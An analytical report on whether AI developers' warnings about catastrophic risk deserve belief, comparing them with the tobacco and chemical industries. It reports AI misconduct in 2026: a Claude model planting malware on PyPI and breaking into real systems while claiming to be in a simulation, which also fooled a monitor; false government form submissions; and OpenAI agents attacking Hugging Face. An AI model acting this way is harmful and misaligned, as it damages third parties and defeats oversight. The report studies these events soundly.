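Most of these channels depend more on epistemic authority than on money. One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Another expert said executives who oppose regulation present engineers as the only people who understand AI well enough to know that it isn't frightening.

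Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy, but they expected weak rules or none if it did. The study is a good guide to what well-placed observers worried about, but the interviewers showed them a list of channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. The counts also can't show which channels worked.

Burying officials in technical material seems to matter less than other channels of influence. Only one expert mentioned it, and Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in public comments on AI policy, where businesses did not supply more technical information than other groups. Companies probably gain more influence from having information that officials can't see.

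In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that could help companies capture regulation, ranging from sponsoring conferences to bribery, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification for the companies' positions was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

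These counts need careful handling. Two researchers read each article separately, and in 35 cases they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. Birhane and colleagues had also collected 25 of the articles because they were about influence over regulation. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture had occurred, so their call for policymakers to treat it as an emergency goes further than their data.

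The study grouped the industry's justifications into 11 types, and none was that AI might be catastrophically dangerous. In the Reuters coverage sampled, from late 2023 to early 2025, companies resisting regulation mostly sounded like companies in any other industry.

### The case that warnings serve the company

Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 and asked for more research into a harm that scientists had already found. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to harms that have not happened yet. Even the nuclear industry, he says, always played down the risk of catastrophe.

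Critics who consider the warnings a business strategy usually make some combination of four claims about what a company gains.

A frightening warning may impress customers and investors, because a model that could threaten humanity must be very capable. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their models dangerous shortly before both companies were expected to sell shares to the public. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a related theory, in which companies exaggerate the danger to present themselves as the only people who can control it. Customers don't much need warnings to judge a released model, since they can try it themselves. But investors are also paying for future models, which they can't test.

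Critics also claim that developers want rules that only large companies can afford. Suppose a safety licence costs $20 million. That would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would take 40% of a start-up's $50 million budget. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to match it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

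This claim is plausible for some rules but weak as a general explanation. Only three of the experts talked about companies using AI policy to limit competition. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars, because that cost already keeps small companies out. Many proposals also apply only to models above a set cost or amount of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups. Another expert doubted that developers were trying to block competitors, since the developers had not yet built successful businesses. That reasoning made sense in 2024, but it no longer applies to companies preparing to list their shares.

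A third claim is that a pause would preserve the leaders' advantage. It would if every company had to stop training at once, but if the rule only limited how capable a model could be, companies below the limit could catch up.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, is a prominent sceptic of the companies' motives. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and he called it a political ploy, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He would rather rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue,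 than on government approval of models.

Sacks's challenge is a sensible test of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would not slow down alone. But a company that sincerely feared AI might also refuse if it expected a less careful competitor to overtake it. So accepting the challenge is stronger evidence about a company's sincerity than refusing it. Sacks is also not a neutral judge, since he advises a president who has tied economic growth closely to the AI industry.

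The last claim is that warnings about the future distract from harm AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. Politicians were debating discrimination, deepfakes and false information when the open letters of 2023 appeared. He says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

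Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026. She said that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, and that militaries were already using AI systems "to kill people". The AP report listed other subjects that companies might prefer to avoid, including surveillance, hacking by their own AI agents and the environmental effects of data centres.

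Shoker and Kayser-Bril make a good point that attention is limited. A senator who spends a hearing on extinction has less time to discuss surveillance. But the order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the AI Act's troubles. The EU passed the act in 2024, after the open letters, and critics of regulation have mostly attacked it with ordinary arguments about innovation and red tape. The warnings could also have distracted policymakers without being intended to. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy together. He thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked and kept using it.

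### Why the warnings may be more than a strategy

Warnings about AI don't benefit the technology industry as a whole. If they did, most of its leaders would give them, but many have dismissed the danger instead. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Two years later Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea overhyped. Both companies have since invested heavily in AI. Warnings might still benefit a company whose main product is the most advanced model, but a company that sells advertising or computer chips has less use for them.

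The warnings have not consistently coincided with the companies' need for money. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, months before he helped found OpenAI. He became more optimistic as the company grew, and in November 2023 said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI's potential benefits in October 2024, while his company was raising money.

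The warnings of September 2026 fit the cynical account better because they came just before the expected share listings. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press in response that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which is also true of Altman. This suggests that the listings didn't create the companies' concern, though they may have affected how loudly the companies expressed it.

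Scientists outside the companies have issued similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the 2023 letter. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and Bengio is an academic. Their agreement is better evidence than a trade association's because neither was speaking for a developer.

But independent scientists don't all agree about the danger. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. A policymaker therefore doesn't have to accept any particular estimate of the danger to reject the idea that companies invented the concern.

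Some employees share the concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to be free to criticise the company, and an Anthropic engineer resigned publicly in September 2026. Anonymous accounts suggest that the worry is widespread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

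Employees usually own shares, so they would lose money if their company couldn't sell its best models. This makes their doubts more credible than an executive's speech. Their doubts still aren't conclusive, because a leak about a model too powerful to release also makes the company sound impressive, and readers can't question anonymous sources. Sacks suggested that the Anthropic engineer's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas. That theory becomes harder to believe as more people give up money or jobs to say the same thing.

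### Sincerity, accuracy and benefit

Arguments about an industry's warnings about its own product often confuse three questions, which are whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, and whether the speaker benefits from it. In the older cases, the answers to these questions often differed. Robert Kehoe was probably sincere about lead but wrong, while DuPont was right to give up CFCs and expected to profit from doing so.

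Each question also needs different evidence. Private messages and costly decisions can show whether executives believe their own warnings, but not whether the warnings are accurate. To judge accuracy, officials need evidence about the models, preferably from tests that outsiders can repeat. Share prices and sales might show whether the company benefited from a warning, but the warning can be true even if it did.

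Officials should also separate a company's account of the danger from its proposed remedy. Suppose a developer says that advanced AI could escape human control, that careful companies should therefore build it first, and that they should help write the rules. Accepting the first claim could lead to costly restrictions on the developer. Accepting the other two would keep it in business and give it influence over its regulator. Hiscott warns that officials who rely on companies for guidance could give those companies more control over their own oversight and create a false sense of security.

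Officials could instead take a developer's warning seriously but get advice on regulation from someone else, much as Congress restricted the CFC replacements that DuPont favoured.

It also matters how specific a warning is. A company commits itself to very little by saying that AI might one day end civilisation, and nobody can check the claim. If it reports that a named model broke out of a test environment, officials have something to investigate, and the company may expose itself to lawsuits. A company can therefore seem candid by issuing many general warnings about the future while hiding its recent failures.

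### Calls for more evidence

The tobacco comparison fits some other parts of the AI debate better. Casper and colleagues examine calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, under which governments would not regulate until there is strong evidence of harm. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024, members of Congress used similar language to oppose a California bill on the risks of advanced AI, and the state's governor vetoed it.

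The people making this argument about AI are mostly politicians, academics and investors, not the developers who warn about their own systems. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. An article by 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of the researchers, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had company ties that the article didn't disclose.

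Similar wording doesn't prove a similar motive. The doctor who testified in 1965 was asking for proof a year after the Surgeon General's committee had published its conclusion on smoking. Scientists have not reached a comparable conclusion on catastrophic risk from AI, so asking for more evidence is more reasonable. The undisclosed company ties are a better reason for suspicion, but the article also recommended reporting incidents and monitoring AI systems, which would produce the evidence it called for.

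Casper and colleagues propose resolving this dispute by distinguishing rules that limit what a company can make, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how the company operates, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence may justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to introduce disclosure rules sooner, because they help officials find out how large the danger is. The team lists 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, the United States had fully put only one of them in place, a government AI institute.

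Without these rules, companies have a reason to avoid learning too much about the dangers of their products. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down possible dangers, because an email from a worried engineer can lose the company a lawsuit. Tobacco companies got similar advice. An AI developer could follow this advice for its own products and still warn publicly about the dangers of AI in general.

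### Academic research and company money

The other resemblance is that academics who might check the industry often depend on it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked for financial ties among computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose financial history they could establish, 32 (97%) had received money from a large technology company at some point.

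That figure has become a standard part of the tobacco comparison, but it sounds worse than it is. It leaves out 16 professors whose ties were unknown. If none of them had ties, the share would fall to 65%. It also counts internships and scholarships from early in a career. Only 19 of the full group of 49 professors (39%) were known to have received direct funding as faculty. Hiscott repeats the 97% without mentioning the 16 professors left out.

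Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to corrupt research, and they note that critics lack the kind of internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. They argue that money can affect which questions researchers ask even if nobody intends it to. Google seems to accept this principle when it suits the company, since it questioned a campaign group's research on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

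Newer figures suggest that direct funding is common but far from universal. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. The company figures are minimums because they exclude unacknowledged funding and other help, such as access to computers.

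About 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 20% of prominent papers had identifiable links to industry and that these papers had about twice the impact of independent work. Companies may have funded better research or stronger researchers, so these figures don't show that the money itself caused the extra attention.

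Company researchers are also writing a smaller share of conference papers than they used to. This could mean that academics are becoming less dependent on companies, or that companies are keeping more of their results private. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five conferences from 2014 to 2024, found that since 2018, papers with company authors have generally described their methods more fully than academic papers have. As with drug trials, a reader can't assume that company research is careless.

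None of these studies measured whether funding affects conclusions about AI risk. Researchers could test this by comparing how company-funded and independent teams judge the same model, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drug. Any bias might differ between developers. Tobacco funding biased research towards finding that smoking was harmless, but an AI developer that warns about extinction might prefer to fund work on future dangers, while one that dismisses those dangers might prefer not to. Company money also hasn't silenced critics, since technology companies have long sponsored the conference where Birhane and colleagues published their attack on the industry.

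Access may be a bigger problem than money. Tobacco researchers could buy the cigarettes they studied, but even a university that refuses every company grant can't study an unreleased AI model unless the developer gives it access.

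## What have AI developers done to lose or earn credibility?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but most also share the fear some of those leaders express that AI could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll survey released on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Because the two figures total 147%, at least 47% of adults must have held both views.

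People can distrust AI companies and still fear AI. Even a warning from a source with a stake should raise the listener's estimate of the danger a little, and Americans had also heard from independent scientists and seen news of AI agents breaking into real companies' systems. Distrust can also add to the fear, because someone who thinks AI executives are reckless has more reason to worry about what they are building. The poll didn't ask whether people believed the companies' warnings, so it can't show which explanation matters most. Many people also had a different danger in mind, with 52% more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

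People who fear a product and distrust its makers have reason to want someone else to check it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In another poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

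Whether developers deserve the distrust found in polls depends on how they have behaved. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), Ezell and Bucknall use the histories of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to classify the ways AI developers might keep others from learning about risks. A company can influence which research gets done (information generation), control who sees the results (visibility), shape how far people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), or avoid recognising a risk at all (acknowledgment). Critics have complained about developers' conduct in all four categories. They also accuse developers of lobbying against rules and abandoning promises, which involve more than controlling information.

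### Control of data and research

Technology companies are unusually well placed to influence research on their products. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that the companies generate and control the data that scientists would need. The companies also have good legal reasons to keep that data private. Climate scientists, by contrast, can take measurements without relying on oil companies.

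Most of their examples concern social media, and many involve Meta, which also trains AI models. One Meta paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being accepted a result as statistically significant if luck alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. Meta's collaborations with academics on the 2020 US election, which looked for possible harm, used a stricter test. One found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Luck alone would produce such a result 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. They treated the drop as not significant, though it would have passed the 10% test in the well-being paper.

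The stricter test had a legitimate purpose. A study that checks many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, and good researchers correct for that. But a company that tests for harms more strictly than for benefits will find more benefits than harms, even if every paper describes its methods honestly.

Readers of the election research didn't know at first that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found weak disclosure of funding. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people the company has funded, but only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge Meta funding. The comparison is rough because it compares people with papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. The team attributes the weak disclosure more to lax habits in the field than to deliberate concealment.

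These practices resemble the lead industry's control over research at a time when nobody else had comparable data. Developers could distort research on frontier risk because they control unreleased models, but these practices aren't evidence that anyone has.

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems were surprised to learn that OpenAI was the funder. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organisation should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions,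 but Besiroglu said it had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping some problems back as a check.

People who saw the FrontierMath score at first thought the test was more independent than it was, just as readers of the glyphosate review did when they didn't know Monsanto staff had helped write it. This affected what Ezell and Bucknall call perceived credibility. But Monsanto influenced the review's content, while nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or changed how Epoch marked the answers. The test also differed from the review in measuring ability rather than danger. Still, if Epoch had named its funder at the start, mathematicians could have asked about OpenAI's access before they contributed.

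### Late notice about government websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had taken actions it should not have, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one type of case as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test had used a public form to send the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August. The State Department said it had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked its systems. The same article reports that Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

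Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September but didn't tell the State Department until 8 October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't mention them at a gathering with President Trump in late September, though it isn't clear how much he knew by then. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that one official accused the company of "hiding the ball".

Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies after finishing its reviews, and that the cases had minimal real-world effect. It says it left out the agencies' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. AI companies also complain that the government's process for reporting incidents is not straightforward.

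The closest historical parallel is DuPont's silence about C8, although DuPont kept its findings from the public for decades until a lawsuit exposed them, while Anthropic reported its own incidents within weeks of finding them. The delay still mattered because a police force with a false homicide tip needs to know immediately, even though a company may reasonably want to check its facts. Anthropic could have sent each agency a short warning at once and the details later, which would have addressed most of the officials' complaint.

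Officials responded by giving companies less discretion. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't report them.

Governments can also delay disclosure. Later in October, Anthropic said that Claude had retrieved totals derived from voter data in Georgia. The company had told the state and the White House, and federal officials had urged Georgia to tell the public sooner, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026). Georgia said that Claude had not accessed its voter registration system.

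### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On the same day as Anthropic's report, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

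Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

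Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. An AI developer has real secrets, including details that would help attackers, and inviting an investigator in doesn't entitle every employee to share everything. But OpenAI has a stake in how people see the dismissals, and it asks them to accept its account without seeing the evidence.

The researchers also fear that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, it has made the company's reassurances less credible, as well as its warnings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that staff who feel free to speak would object to 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If nobody objects, the chance of danger falls to 3%. If fear reduces the 90% to 50%, it falls only to 12%. OpenAI would then find it harder to convince anyone that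 a safe model was safe, even if it had good grounds for firing all three.

The nearest parallel is the tobacco industry, whose lawyers helped decide what its scientists studied and what the companies wrote down. An important difference is that OpenAI invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, more than a month before the dismissals.

### Warnings in public, lobbying on audits

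In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* contrasts such statements with a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, that technology companies have long promoted one message in public while paying lobbyists to work against it. Bores cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

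The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to make AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million hire independent evaluators, who would assess the catastrophic risks of their models every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the plan as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. Developers would have to publish the results, but the state could not use them to halt development, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The maximum fine would be $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

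OpenAI argued that such frequent reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could help people defend themselves. It wanted states to follow Illinois, which requires one audit a year. In September, one of its top executives also endorsed a plan to require outside checks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI's position is therefore more consistent than Bores suggests, but the two states' audits differ in scope as well as frequency. Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety rules, while Massachusetts evaluators would also judge what harm its models could do. A company with weak rules could pass an Illinois audit by obeying them. The American Petroleum Institute had a similar conflict of interest when it supplied drilling standards and lobbied for the companies that had to meet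 them. OpenAI's knowledge of its models is useful to legislators, but they shouldn't rely on the company to decide how strictly those models should be checked.

Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal and argued that companies should not assess their own safety, which put it at odds with OpenAI and Google (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). Milgrom and Roberts's work suggests that rivals who disagree are more useful to officials than rivals who want the same thing. The House version of the bill did not include the proposal, and the two chambers were still negotiating in early December. If they don't agree by 5 January 2027, the proposal will lapse (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

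OpenAI has been frank about lacking a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged the gap to Axios and called it "the big issue". He said that OpenAI was working on a policy and that other companies lacked one too.

Anthropic's lobbying has also confused officials. Although it had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, in October it put forward an AI safety bill that would have done so. The bill also defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, one of Anthropic's senior policy officials backed away from parts of the bill. The company says it has always opposed overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them.

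That condition makes Anthropic's position coherent but imprecise, since the company's critics may not agree that the rules in its own bill were rigorous enough. The complaint about the 50 deaths is weaker, because Anthropic didn't invent the approach. Landmark state laws, including California's, also define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths, so officials who object to the number should object to it in those laws as well.

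### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would carry on, and the world might be no safer.

In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Axios reported. His charge doesn't make Anthropic's warnings false, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway, out of ambition or because it thinks someone worse otherwise would.

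The abandoned commitment does show how little a voluntary promise binds a company. Britain's tobacco companies broke their agreements while using them to keep binding rules away, whereas Anthropic changed its policy openly. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that can cancel the promise at that point has committed to little. Officials should treat a developer's remaining voluntary commitments as a description of its current plans. Anthropic's own argument about competitors supports much the same conclusion, since it implies that only rules binding every company can reliably produce a pause.

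### Correcting the record

Some of the best evidence in the developers' favour is how Anthropic corrected a mistake. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

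Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment. In the worst case, the Claude Mythos 5 model had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database, writing throughout the incident that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested that belief by rerunning the model from various points in the record with different evidence. When it was clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that excused its actions, and that the company had been wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

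The assessment contained other embarrassing admissions:

- Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth break-in, from January.
- Its testing before release had not warned it that misalignment this severe was present.
- One new type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

These are statements against interest, specific enough to check. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR see other transcripts and question its staff. That agreement makes the candour a little less impressive, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR and so had reason to expect that outsiders would notice anything it left out. Outside testers had also reported an incident of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that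 on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet.

The assessment's reassurances deserve less weight than its admissions. Anthropic said the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs of one simulated test, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the company designed and ran that test itself, and warned that the results might not carry over to the real world. It also used the incidents to support its case for slowing AI development across the industry, a policy in which it has a stake.

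Anthropic acknowledged within weeks that its first account had been too favorable to its product. DuPont and the tobacco companies made no comparable admission about their early findings. Officials can't yet know whether Anthropic would be as open about a failure that threatened its whole business.

### Has anyone shown that developers hid what they knew?

The tobacco companies lost their remaining credibility when internal documents contradicted their public claims. None of the episodes involving OpenAI and Anthropic has produced comparable evidence about frontier risk. Anthropic reported the government-website incidents late, but it had not denied them. Its July explanation of the break-ins was wrong, but nothing suggests it knew this at the time. OpenAI hasn't released the details of its case against the three researchers. The researchers say publicly that the company put its interests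 first, but they don't say it lied about what its models could do.

Employees of AI developers have also voiced alarming views in public, whereas at Exxon, scientists' projections were more alarming than what executives told the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Writing in support of Coxon, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people.

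Among companies that train AI models, the closest parallel to the tobacco and PFAS cases is an accusation that Meta concealed the risks of products other than its models. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality headsets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the employees said Meta had deleted evidence of harm and its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, the parallel is close, and officials would have good reason to discount Meta's assurances about its other products.

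No document has surfaced in these disputes showing that an AI developer knew of a danger and kept quiet, or that executives who warned of extinction privately thought the risk was small. That is only mildly reassuring for an industry this young. The tobacco companies' papers took about 40 years to come out, and technology companies also bind their researchers with confidentiality agreements. Such documents could still emerge, and evidence that executives privately doubted their own warnings would damage those warnings far more than any inconsistent lobbying has.

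## What happens to safety policy when AI developers are not believed?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" about the pace of AI. Eight days later, after more warnings from people at Anthropic, President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy the world a hoax. By early December his administration had got six companies to promise outside audits, but it had not limited how fast they could develop AI. Distrust of the companies was one reason for this, though probably not the main one.

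### A week of warnings

Pachocki wrote that AI models would soon be able to improve themselves without human help, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Researchers call this recursive self-improvement and worry that each system could build a stronger one faster than people could check it. Pachocki hoped that AI companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards, according to 杨's Chinese news article *AI面临失控？*.

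OpenAI itself was speeding up. The company said its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Nolan adds that Pachocki favoured binding rules as well as voluntary restraint, which makes sense for someone whose own employer was still speeding up.

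Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Two colleagues still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, but he thought the risk from present models was low and worried about the far more capable systems that recursive self-improvement might produce.

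That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

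Amodei wanted companies to slow down rather than stop. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had endorsed a possible pause by the end of the weekend. Stock markets dipped the following Monday.

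### The response in Washington

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had already called the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and the hosts of his podcast later suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season.

In six social media posts on 14 September, Trump compared fear of AI to the investigation of his links to Russia and to the "Global Warming Scam", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and asked why AI companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

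Sacks and Trump can't both be right about how regulation would affect AI companies. Officials should discount Anthropic's warnings if regulation would protect it from competitors, as Sacks believes. But if regulation would bankrupt Anthropic, as Trump's view implies, its warnings go against its own interest and deserve more weight than usual. Trump instead treated the cost to the companies as a reason for suspicion.

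Many lawmakers took the warnings more seriously. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who answered Coxon's post by calling for regulation. Nineteen were Democrats, and the three Republicans included Senator Ted Cruz. Lawmakers could believe Coxon without trusting his former employers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, called the companies "out of control" and wanted to push out the executives responsible for dangerous models.

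Congress still had no agreed plan. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, talked of a "partnership" with AI companies. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. A senator who wanted to follow the developers' advice would have had to choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

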